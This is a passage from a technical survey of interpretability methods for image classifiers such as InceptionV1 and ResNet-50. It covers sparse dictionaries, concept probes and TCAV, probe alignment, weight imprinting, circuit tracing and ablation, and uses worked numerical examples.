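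Colin and colleagues partly answer this by estimating how sensitive the class logit is to each channel and each entry, multiplying its activation by the gradient. The entries mattered as much as the channels in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG16, so they are relevant to the classifier. But an entry that only groups similar photographs could also pass this test. A useful control would be to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If people recognised the resulting entries just as easily, the clarity would come from the photographs.

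### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The curve detectors of module 3b are a good test for a dictionary because researchers understand them well. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many entries as channels. He then inspected photographs from ten levels of activation. On synthetic curves, some entries closely matched the known detectors. Others responded to orientations that no single channel covers, much like a3 in the example above.

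Gorton also found channels that the dictionary splits. One channel responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The dictionary has separate entries for boundaries in general and for boundaries with fur. Another channel responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary splits it into an entry for each orientation and a third that still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third entry was a failure of the autoencoder and retrained the autoencoder with higher penalties. The maximum activation of the double-curve entry fell, and those of the single-curve entries rose.

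Her suspicion is reasonable, but the same result shows that the penalty affects which features appear in the dictionary. Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples without testing how typical they are. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues the work on branches and finds examples of superposition across layers, but likewise concludes that a view of the whole network is still missing.

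Later work gives reason to doubt that the new curve detectors are separate features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle, which stood in for a feature that varies continuously, such as orientation. Each dictionary entry was active on one arc, and together the entries covered the circle. Using more and narrower arcs lowered the loss slightly. In such a case, the number of entries reflects the size of the dictionary and provides little information about the network.

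The three-attribute example fits this reading too. Its directions lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle. The vector (0.5, 0.866), which the table lists as a1 and a2 together, is also the point at 60 degrees. Nobody can tell from this layer's activations alone whether two attributes are present or one continuous attribute has an intermediate value.

Such features could also use up a dictionary's entries. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common feature of this kind took so many that a dictionary of 100 million entries captured only 3 million features. But when the strength of the feature also varied, as it probably does in real networks, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra entries after about two per dimension. The researchers leave open which case applies in practice.

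They also trained a dictionary of 7,680 entries on module 3b of InceptionV1, and a meaningful fraction of the entries had a nearly identical neighbour. This would happen if entries divided a circle of directions into 24 equal arcs, since neighbouring entries would have a cosine similarity of 0.97. It would also happen if the dictionary simply contained duplicates, because the L1 penalty is the same for one entry with a coefficient of 1 as for two copies with coefficients of 0.5 each.

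*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) takes the continuous view furthest. It replaces single directions with blocks of several directions that become active together. The length of a block's coefficient vector shows how strongly a feature is present, and the vector's orientation within the block shows which variant of the feature it is. In InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions stayed active for curves of every orientation. The paper concludes that the many curve entries in Gorton's dictionary are an artefact of the method.

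As a curve rotates through a full turn, 59 per cent of the variance in the block's values comes from a component that completes one cycle, 18 per cent from one that completes two and 12 per cent from one that completes three. The two-cycle component has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this component to explain why some known channels respond to both.

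This describes the curve detectors more compactly than a long list of separate entries, but it too depends on a method with built-in assumptions. In a test on artificial data, blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each feature's variance and single directions about 53 per cent, though the researchers had generated the data from the kind of continuous features that blocks assume. A block of 16 directions can also hold several separate features, so showing that InceptionV1 treats orientation as one quantity would require finding out how later layers use it.

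Continuous features would also help explain why dictionaries differ between training runs. Three entries at 60, 180 and 300 degrees cover a circle as well as three at 0, 120 and 240, and which set a run learns would depend on its random starting weights. An investigator can train several autoencoders, match their entries by cosine similarity, and name only those that recur. The investigator should probably treat as one feature any entries that move along a circle from run to run.

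### Editing and suppressing entries

If an entry captures something that the classifier relies on, changing the entry should change the output. *SALVE* tests this on a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes, by editing the weights between the 512 averaged channels and the class logits. To suppress an entry, it replaces the weight w(i,j) of class i for channel j with

w(i,j) × max(0, 1 − α|dⱼ|),

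where dⱼ is the weight of channel j in the entry's direction and α sets the strength of the edit. A plus sign in place of the minus strengthens the entry instead.

Suppressing the main entry for churches lowered accuracy on churches to near zero and barely affected the other classes. Edits for the other classes worked similarly. As the strength of the edit, α, increased, accuracy on a class stayed stable at first and then dropped sharply, at a value of α that differed between classes. The directions varied between training runs, but the effect of the edit was consistent across ten retrained autoencoders, which partly answers the objection about instability.

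The formula uses the absolute value of dⱼ, however, so the edit turns down every channel in which the entry has a large weight, positive or negative, and does not isolate a direction. In the three-attribute example, a2 and a3 both have absolute weights of 0.5 and 0.866, so suppressing one is the same edit as suppressing the other.

*SALVE* also compares its method with two others. One, adapted from ROME, an editing method for language models, changes the final weights using the activations of a single example image. It needs no dictionary, yet it also reduced accuracy on the chosen class to near zero with little effect elsewhere. Success at removing a class is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found the right directions.

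An entry for towers is more informative because it is active for two classes, churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches, a difference nobody could have predicted from the entry's pictures alone. The classifier can presumably also recognise churches by other features, such as steeples or stained glass.

Sharma set individual entries to zero directly. The classifier, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma picked eight entries with a recognisable theme, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and used the 50 image patches that activated each one most. Some interventions blurred the photograph, and others changed the entry's coefficient and passed the rebuilt activations on to the classifier. The table gives averages over the eight entries, and the control is a random region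 or a random entry:

| Intervention | Drop in the correct logit | Drop for the control | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22% |
| Set the entry to zero at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Set the entry to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |

Sharma measured the last two drops against a reconstruction with all entries intact, so they exclude any damage done by the autoencoder. Blurring the larger region had about 46 times the effect of removing the entry everywhere, but blurring also removes whatever the other 8,191 entries respond to in that region. The entries therefore identify regions that matter, but no single entry accounts for much of the evidence.

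Setting a randomly chosen entry to zero is a weak control for the dictionary entries. The dictionary is sparse, so a random entry is usually inactive already, and setting it to zero has no effect. A fairer comparison would set to zero another entry that is strongly active at the same position.

For three of the eight entries, all of the top 50 patches came from one aircraft family. For example, the top patches for the entry that Sharma describes mainly as rear landing gear show only Boeing 737s. The network may well have a feature for the landing gear of that aircraft. But the training photographs supplied only about 392,000 vectors, or 48 per entry, so the autoencoder may also have learned entries for groups of similar photographs. Testing the entry on pictures of other aircraft with similar landing gear, and of Boeing 737s with their wheels retracted, would help show whether it responds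 to the landing gear or to the aircraft. Sharma also proposes suppressing groups of related entries together, which would show how many must be suppressed before the logit falls as far as it does after a blur.

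## Training a probe for a named attribute

To train a probe, an investigator names an attribute, collects images with and without it, and fits a direction that separates the network's activations on the two sets. With a sparse dictionary, training finds the directions first and someone has to name them afterwards. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to monitor how well each layer separates a network's own classes. They found that the classes became easier to separate linearly at each deeper layer.

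### From example images to a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the idea to any attribute that a person can illustrate with pictures:

1. Collect a positive set, such as pictures of striped objects, and a negative set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations h of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier, which accepts an image if v · h + b is greater than zero.
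4. Scale v to a length of 1 and keep it as the attribute's direction, called a concept activation vector or CAV.

The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and the attribute need not be one of its classes. For some attributes, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures estimates how well the attribute can be read from the layer. Colours were easy to read at every depth, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers.

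Kim and colleagues also applied activation maximisation to the directions for knitted textures, corgis and huskies, and considered the images recognisable.

### What the TCAV score measures

To test whether a readable attribute also influences the output, Kim and colleagues measure how the logit of class c changes with a small step along v. For an image x, the rate of change is

S(x) = ∇logit(c) · v,

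where ∇logit(c) contains the rate at which the logit changes with each activation in the layer. The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (images of class c with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class c).

A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit for 90 per cent of zebra photographs. A score near 0.5 suggests the attribute has no consistent effect.

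To test the TCAV score, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the caption named the right class. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much the network relied on the object. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers followed this accuracy closely. However, they trained the caption probe on captions surrounded by scrambled pixels, which kept the caption separate from the object, and attributes in ordinary photographs are usually harder to separate.

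The score uses only the sign of S(x), so values of 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and −2 for four images give a score of 0.75, although the average slope is −0.485. S(x) is also the slope at only one point, so finding out how far the logit would fall without the attribute requires an intervention such as ablation.

Even a probe trained on a random set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and reject the attribute unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In InceptionV1, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras. The test protects against chance results but not against a biased positive set. If most of the striped pictures show animals, all 500 probes will respond partly to animals, and their scores will be similar.

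Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, identify another problem. If an attribute has no real influence, S(x) is close to zero and its sign depends on which pictures the investigator happened to collect. More pictures make the direction more stable, but the sign remains a coin toss. They replace each image's yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S(x) / τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard deviation that S(x) would have if someone retrained the probe on new pictures, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below that value. A slope one tenth of τ counts as 0.54, and a slope twice as large as τ counts as 0.98. The new score is steadier, but it measures confidence in the sign, not the size of the effect. With enough pictures, τ becomes so small that even a negligible slope scores close to 1. The average of S(x) is therefore worth reporting too.

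After the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, only average pooling and a linear layer remain, so the gradient is the same for every image. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) points out that each probe's TCAV score is then exactly 0 or 1. Averaging over 20 probes, as that study did, gives only the share of probes whose dot product with the class weights is positive.

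### How correlated images bend a probe

The layer with two channels and three attributes, a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and a3 = (−0.5, −0.866), shows how a biased set of images affects a probe. Suppose an investigator wants a probe for a1, but half of the positive images also contain a2. The negative images show a2 alone and a3 alone in equal number. The simplest probe direction is the mean activation of the positives minus that of the negatives:

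```
Positives:   ½ (1, 0) + ½ (0.5, 0.866)           = (0.75, 0.433)
Negatives:   ½ (−0.5, 0.866) + ½ (−0.5, −0.866)  = (−0.5, 0)
Difference:                                        (1.25, 0.433)
```

This direction is tilted about 19 degrees from a1 towards a2. If every positive image had contained only a1, the difference would have been (1.5, 0), which points exactly along a1.

The probe's accuracy gives no warning:

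| Attributes present | Dot product with (1.25, 0.433) |
|---|---|
| a1 | 1.25 |
| a1 and a2 | 1.00 |
| a2 | −0.25 |
| a3 | −1.00 |

Any threshold between −0.25 and 1 classifies all the images correctly. But if a class has a weight of 0 on the first channel and 1 on the second, a step along the probe direction raises its logit for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. Yet the attribute has no effect on the class, because a step along a1 leaves the logit unchanged.

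A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two sets does better here. The closest positive and negative points, (0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, 0.866), differ only in the first channel, so the classifier's direction is exactly a1. This result depends on the negatives that contain a2. With only a3 as a negative, the classifier's direction would be 30 degrees from a1, and the difference of means would be 46 degrees from it. Random negatives may include few images like those containing a2, so it is worth collecting some on purpose.

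A classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the attribute. Suppose the first channel contains the attribute plus an unrelated fluctuation, and the second contains only the fluctuation. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the attribute's direction, (1, 0). The difference of means gives (1, 0) because the fluctuation averages out.

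For this reason Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend the difference of means, which they call a pattern-CAV. They compared images with and without an artificial attribute, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph, and took the change in activations as the attribute's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than a classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the images better. They accept that a classifier may be better at detecting whether an attribute is present. They leave correlated attributes to future work, and the example with a2 shows why their recommendation may not hold for such attributes.

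Correlations can also mislead someone who audits a finished network on new images. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG-16 to classify skin lesions. They audited it on images with an artificial microscope lens, which the network had never seen in training and so could not have learned to rely on. The linear probe's score for the lens increased as the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the audit images rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The score reached 12 per cent of the total for 18 attributes and classes, more than twice an equal share.

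Rane and colleagues propose dividing a layer's variance among all the attributes and classes together. Their method assigned the lens less than 1 per cent of the variance in the last two layers. However, it gives any shared variance to the strongest contributor, so it might miss a weaker attribute that the network also uses.

### Measuring whether a probe matches its attribute

In *Probing the Probes* (November 2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke investigated how often accurate probes detect something other than their attribute. They trained probes on a late layer of ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object from Broden, the labelled image collection used in Network Dissection. Each probe had 50 positive and 50 negative training images. Because each image produces many thousands of activations, every probe classified its training images perfectly.

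In their first experiment, they trained a probe for horses, for example, and collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe using these false positives as positive examples. On test images of the real attributes, the second kind of probe averaged 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which often occur together.

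The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on correlated features such as grass. The experiment shows that a probe can be fairly accurate even when none of its training images contain its attribute. It is weaker evidence that ordinary probes rely on correlated features, because the second probe was trained on images selected using the first. Even if the first probe's direction were perfect, the second would learn something similar from images that scored highly along that direction by chance.

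Better evidence comes from a comparison of several types of probe:

- A classifier probe separates the positive and negative images by logistic regression.
- A pattern probe uses the difference of means.
- A segmentation probe also needs a mask that marks where the object is. At each position p it multiplies the activations by its weights and adds up the products, and training adjusts the weights until the resulting map matches the mask.
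- A mixed probe averages the classifier and segmentation directions.

Each type comes in two versions. The first has a separate weight for every channel at every position, while the second has one weight per channel, like a convolutional filter.

The study proposes three kinds of alignment measure, meaning measures of how well a direction captures the intended attribute. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images after the researchers replace the background with a random image that lacks the attribute. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that lies on the object,

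Σ m(p) e(p) / Σ e(p),

where e(p) is the evidence at position p, with negative values set to zero, and m(p) is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's output changes when an image is flipped, turned grey, given random noise or moved to a new background:

R = 1 − average of |v · Δh| / ‖Δh‖,

where Δh is the resulting change in activations.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
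|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Classifier, one weight per channel | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern, one weight per channel | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, one weight per channel | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
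| Mixed, one weight per channel | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

A more accurate probe isn't always better aligned. Segmentation probes have the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest hard accuracy. Among the other types, more accurate probes tend to be better aligned, and using one weight per channel improves both ordinary and hard accuracy for every type in the table. Accuracy can therefore help in choosing between similar probes, but high accuracy doesn't establish that a probe has found its attribute.

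Guessing would give a hard accuracy of 50 per cent, so even the best probe does only modestly well. Some of the drop may be due to the pasting, which can leave unnatural edges and lighting. Pasting horses onto other pastures, as well as onto unrelated backgrounds, would separate the effect of pasting from the effect of losing the grass.

The robustness measure is the least convincing of the three. In a layer with 100,000 activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change, so its expected score is about 0.997. That is higher than the score of any probe in the table, though a random direction detects nothing. Robustness is informative only alongside a measure of how well the probe detects the attribute.

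More training images helped classifier and segmentation probes, but pattern probes hardly improved. The researchers attribute this to the averaging in pattern probes. If 99 of 100 horse images contain grass, the one horse on a beach barely changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to include it. They still recommend pattern probes when there are few training images.

### Pictures of probe directions

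*Probing the Probes* also compares images optimised for classifier and segmentation probes. The images for classifier probes show boats with water, cars with roads, and horses with grass or hay. Images for segmentation probes contain less of this background, but these probes are biased towards textures that cover the whole object. For instance, photographs that score highly for "car" on a segmentation probe show mostly shiny metal.

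These images can help an investigator correct a probe. The researchers took the classifier direction v for cars and the direction u learned from false positives, and removed the part they had in common:

v − (u · v) u,

where u and v both have a length of 1. Vegetation and road were much less prominent in the image for the corrected direction. The subtraction may remove part of the attribute too, if real car features also contributed to the false positives, so the corrected probe needs testing on new photographs.

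Optimised images don't reveal every correlation. Maps of the evidence on real photographs showed that probes for buildings often relied on the upper corners, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Other visualisations didn't show this clearly. A probe's optimised image is most useful when it contains something unexpected. A recognisable building is only weak support for the label, particularly since the viewer already knows what the probe was meant to detect.

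A misaligned direction can still give sensible TCAV scores. With every type of probe, scores for the "dog" direction averaged about 0.7 across ImageNet's dog breeds and were close to 0.5 for most other classes. But in several other late layers, the scores for dog breeds did not clearly stand out, so a TCAV score from a single layer is provisional. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which probes for one attribute disagree between layers, and finds that probes can also depend on where the attribute appears in the image.

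### Imprinting a new output unit

Weight imprinting turns a probe into part of the network. In *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights*, Qi, Brown and Lowe added new classes to a trained classifier without further training. Let e(x) be the activations of the layer before the logits, scaled to a length of 1. For n example images, the new unit's weights are

w = m / ‖m‖, where m = (e(x₁) + … + e(xₙ)) / n.

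The unit's logit is s (w · e(x)), with no bias. The network learns the scale s during its original training. Without s, no logit could exceed 1, and with 100 classes the softmax could not give any class a probability above 7 per cent.

The researchers trained a version of InceptionV1 on 100 species of bird, then added 100 more by imprinting. When the network had to choose among all 200 species, it identified 21.3 per cent of test photographs of the new ones after one example of each, and 49.3 per cent after 20. Further training of the whole network raised the 20-example result to 68.8 per cent.

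An imprinted unit is a mean-activation probe. It resembles a pattern probe but omits subtracting the mean of the negative images, so it can pick up more of what accompanies the attribute. In the three-attribute example, the positive images would give it the direction of (0.75, 0.433), which is 30 degrees from a1, compared with 19 degrees for the pattern probe.

An investigator can visualise an imprinted unit by maximising its logit, as for any other class. Because e(x) has length 1, this maximises a cosine similarity, so the image may activate the channels only weakly. If all the example photographs show a bird on water, the optimised image may well include water.

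Using a single mean also assumes that the examples form one cluster. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) describes a variant that divides them into several clusters and imprints the centre of each. The paper also discusses neural collapse, in which a network's last-layer weights converge to its class means. The more this happens, the closer trained class units are to mean-activation probes, though complete collapse is unrealistic.

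Weight imprinting is the reverse of parameter imprinting. If a unit read pixels directly and someone set its weights to the average of several photographs, activation maximisation would return that average with its contrast adjusted. In a deep network, it instead returns an image that produces the stored combination of activations, and this image may not look like any of the photographs.

### Units, dictionary entries and probes compared

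The table compares what an investigator can learn about an attribute from each kind of object.

| | Single unit | Sparse dictionary entry | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attribute | A person or program that interprets the unit's images | A person or program that interprets the entry after training | The investigator, before training |
| Labels needed | None to make the pictures, but labelled images to test a name | None to learn the entry, but labelled images to test a name | Images with and without the attribute, and masks for a segmentation probe |
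| What it can discover | Unexpected patterns that one channel detects | Unexpected patterns, including those spread over several channels | Whether a layer contains information about an attribute someone already has in mind |
| Typical error | A name that fits only some of what activates the unit | An entry that reflects the dictionary's settings or a group of similar photographs | A direction that includes other attributes correlated with the named one |
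| Check for that error | Images from the whole range of activations, and controlled images that vary one attribute at a time | Retraining with other settings and random starts, and testing on new kinds of images | Images that separate the attribute from its usual companions, such as horses on beaches and empty pastures |

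## Tracing how units produce a class decision

Unit names, dictionary entries and accurate probes all describe what a layer's activations contain. To explain how the network gets from those activations to a class such as "sports car", an investigator has to trace a circuit, a set of units and the weights between them that together compute something. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares this to working out what a program does from its compiled instructions. In this comparison, the weights are the instructions, and unit names help as variable names would.

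### From a name to a mechanism

The work has four steps:

1. Read the weights. List the earlier channels with the largest positive and negative weights into the unit, and note where in the filter those weights lie.
2. Predict from the weights which images should activate the unit and which should not.
3. Test the predictions on controlled images, including some on which a rival explanation predicts a different response.
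4. Ablate the unit and measure what happens to the class logits.

The first three steps explain how the network computes the unit's activation. Only ablation shows whether the class decision depends on that activation. Sawant and Krejčí describe a similar cycle of decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. The cycle restarts whenever validation fails.

The investigator should write down the predictions before measuring any activation, because weights are easy to over-interpret. Someone who already believes that a unit detects cars will find car parts among its inputs.

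### The car detector

Olah and colleagues found that the car detector in module 4c of InceptionV1 looks for windows in the upper part of its filter and wheels in the lower part. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of their article, lists the car body as a third input. The weights below are invented, but they follow this plan:

| Part of the filter | Window channel | Body channel | Wheel channel |
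|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose each input has an activation of 1 wherever its part appears, and the unit has a bias of −3. A car with a window at the top, a body in the middle and at the bottom, and wheels at the bottom gives the unit an activation of 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 3. If something hides the wheels, the activation falls to 1. A bicycle, which has only the wheels, gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

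The most useful prediction is that the unit will be inactive for a car with its wheels at the top, its window at the bottom and its body unchanged, because the sum is then −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. A unit that only counted car parts would respond as strongly as it does to a normal car. A collage is better for this test than an upside-down photograph, because the window channel might not detect upside-down windows. The investigator should check that the three inputs are still active on the collage.

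Olah and colleagues base their account of the car channel on weights and pictures rather than on an experiment of this kind. They follow the signal only as far as the next module, where polysemantic units carry it and the weights become much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The published trace therefore stops three modules before the class logits.

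### The curve detectors

The curve detectors in module 3b are a better test of the method because they are only a few layers from the pixels and curves are easy to draw. Their main inputs are detectors for lines and simpler curves in module 3a.

No single weight connects a 3a channel to a curve detector. A 1 by 1 filter first reduces the number of channels, and a 5 by 5 filter then reads the result. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together:

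W(k,p) = Σ u(m,p) v(k,m),

where v(k,m) is the weight from channel k of module 3a to intermediate channel m, u(m,p) is the weight from m to the curve detector at position p of the filter, and the sum runs over all m. The product ignores the ReLU on the intermediate channels, so it is an approximation.

When an early curve detector has the same orientation as the later unit, the combined weights between them are positive along an arc and slightly negative or zero around it. The later unit therefore responds to smaller curves that follow the arc at each point. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. When the early detector's orientation differs only slightly from the later unit's, the positive weights are often larger at the end of the arc that the early detector matches better.

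This reading predicts a strong response to a curve of the right orientation, a weaker one to an angle, and suppression by a curve facing the other way. The main tests concern channel 3b:379:

| Test | Result | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Draw curves of many orientations, radii and colours | Activations reach 24 standard deviations above the data set's average, and colour makes little difference | The unit detects something that accompanies curves in photographs, such as clocks |
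| Draw angles and round them off gradually | The response grows as the shape gets rounder | Any shape with an edge in the right direction works equally well |
| Rotate photographs | One detector's response fades as its neighbour's rises | Each channel detects a different kind of object that happens to be curved |
| Label over 800 photographs without seeing the activations | Clear and imperfect curves supply 55 per cent of the total activation | Curves matter only in a few extreme cases |
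| Set the weights by hand | The new units respond much like the originals to drawn curves | The account of the weights leaves out something essential |

The 55 per cent is the least reassuring of these results. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. When the researchers visualised which inputs from module 3a had activated the unit, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated photographs. This explanation is plausible, but searching for missed curves only in photographs that activate the unit can only raise the figure. Someone who doesn't know the activations should also search photographs that leave the unit inactive, since faint curves may be just as common there.

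A person can look at thousands of weights and give a convincing explanation of them that would not work as a computation. To rule this out, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, up to the curve detectors. They compared the rebuilt detectors with the originals on synthetic curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations.

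The explanation is therefore sufficient to produce curve detection. It may still be incomplete, because tests on synthetic curves can't reveal a second function in the original detectors, and the handmade ones lack the originals' tolerance of colour and texture. A harder test would replace the original channels in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and measure the loss of accuracy. If the loss was much smaller than after deleting the curve detectors, the explanation would cover most of what later layers use them for.

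Some behaviour remains unexplained even in curve detectors. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift their activation by several standard deviations. They also respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, and *Curve Detectors* offers several possible reasons without choosing between them.

### Ablating a channel at the last layer

The final layer is the one place where an investigator can calculate a channel's contribution to a class exactly. Suppose a channel has an average activation of 0.8 and a weight of 1.5 for "sports car". It adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to that logit. If the logit is 4.0 and the only other class has a logit of 3.2, the probability of "sports car" is

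1 / (1 + exp(3.2 − 4.0)) = 0.69.

Without the channel, the logit is 2.8 and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(3.2 − 2.8)) = 0.40, so the network's decision changes.

This assumes that the channel has a weight of 0 for the other class. If that weight were also 1.5, both logits would fall by 1.2 and the probability would stay at 0.69. A channel can therefore add a lot to a logit without affecting the choice between two classes, so the investigator should also look at the difference between the weights.

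The result also depends on what replaces the activation:

| Replacement | Value | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 4.00 | 0.69 |
| Zero | 0 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Average over all photographs | 0.5 | 3.55 | 0.59 |
| Value from a photograph of the other class | 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.44 |

Setting the channel to zero removes everything it adds. Setting it to its average removes only what is unusual about this photograph, and the decision stays the same. Setting it to its value from another photograph is an equally valid test, but it measures something different from the other two, which is how much the channel helps to distinguish the two images.

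Zero is a natural replacement value for a unit that is usually inactive, such as channel 3b:379, which is active in only 11 per cent of cases across the data set. If a channel's average activation always lies between 0.4 and 0.9, setting it to zero gives the network a value it never otherwise encounters. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the results of replacing activations can depend on how the activations are replaced and how the effect is measured. A report of an ablation should therefore include the replacement value and the changes in both the logit and the probability.

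### Why earlier layers don't add up

Exact accounting also works across any single layer up to the ReLU, but it fails once the signal passes through the ReLU and further layers. The invented car detector has an activation of 3. Removing the window, body or wheel channel alone lowers its sum by 2, so the three effects add up to 6, twice the activation. Removing all three lowers the activation by only 3, because the sum becomes negative and the ReLU outputs zero.

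Max pooling can hide the importance of activations that are tested one at a time. If two activations in a pool are both 3, removing either one leaves the output at 3, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs and larger groups solves this in principle, but 500 channels already make 124,750 pairs.

Other parts of a network can also make up for a missing unit. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later components partly compensated for ablated ones, to a degree that varied between inputs. They compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but the song recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The measured effect of an ablation therefore combines the loss of the unit with the response of everything downstream.

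Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. If ablating a unit lowers the "sports car" logit, the unit might detect cars, shiny surfaces or roads. To identify its role, the investigator has to predict which images and later units the ablation should affect and which it should not.

InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads, for example, has separate pathways over three layers for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. If this account is right, removing a detector from the right-facing pathway should mainly make the network worse at recognising animals that face right. Olah reports in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks did cause the network to misclassify such animals. This effect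 is much more specific than a general loss of accuracy, which almost any damage could produce. The matching control is the error rate for animals facing left, which should hardly change.

### Splitting a channel by the paths that feed it

Circuits are hardest to follow through polysemantic channels. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting such a channel according to its inputs. The method starts with channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 that matter to two classes. A channel matters to a class if it supplies more than 3 per cent of the logit's total attribution (activation multiplied by gradient) in over 75 per cent of the class's training images.

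For each of the two classes, the researchers then list how much every channel in the previous layer contributes, averaged over the training images. They treat the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two lists is below 0.5. Channel 1660, for instance, matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its two lists have a similarity of 0.47.

To split a channel, they make three copies of it and delete some of the incoming weights from each. Take a channel that computes 2p + 2q + 0.5r, where p is active for the segments of digits, q for florets and r for both kinds of image:

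| Image | Original | First copy, 2p + 0.5r | Second copy, 2q + 0.5r | Residual copy, 0.5r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (p = 1, q = 0, r = 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cauliflower (p = 0, q = 1, r = 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The first two copies both include r, so adding them would count r twice. Subtracting the residual copy corrects this and leaves the network's output unchanged.

Hesse and colleagues measured the copies on validation images for all channels that met their definition. On images of the first class, the first copy's activation was 114 per cent of the original channel's, and the second copy's was −9 per cent. On images of the second class, the figures were −21 and 125 per cent. The residual was close to zero in both cases. When they synthesised images for the two copies of channel 1660, clocks and cauliflowers mostly appeared separately, though faint cauliflower patterns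 remained in the clock image.

The separation is partly by design, because the researchers chose which weights to delete to maximise it on the training images. The validation results show that it carries over to new photographs, but not that the two classes have nothing in common, since left-facing and right-facing dog heads also reach a unit through different paths without making it polysemantic. Hesse and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 because almost all pairs of classes below it have unrelated meanings in WordNet, a database of word meanings, but objects with unrelated names can share a shape. The things that unit 4e:55 responds to may also share a shape.

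The split also describes only the channel's inputs. The classifier still receives the recombined channel, which supports both classes, so a photograph of a clock raises the "cauliflower" logit too. The classifier needs other channels to distinguish the two. *DUNE* (2026) also addresses the problem of separating polysemantic neurons without losing predictive performance.

### Large activations and important units

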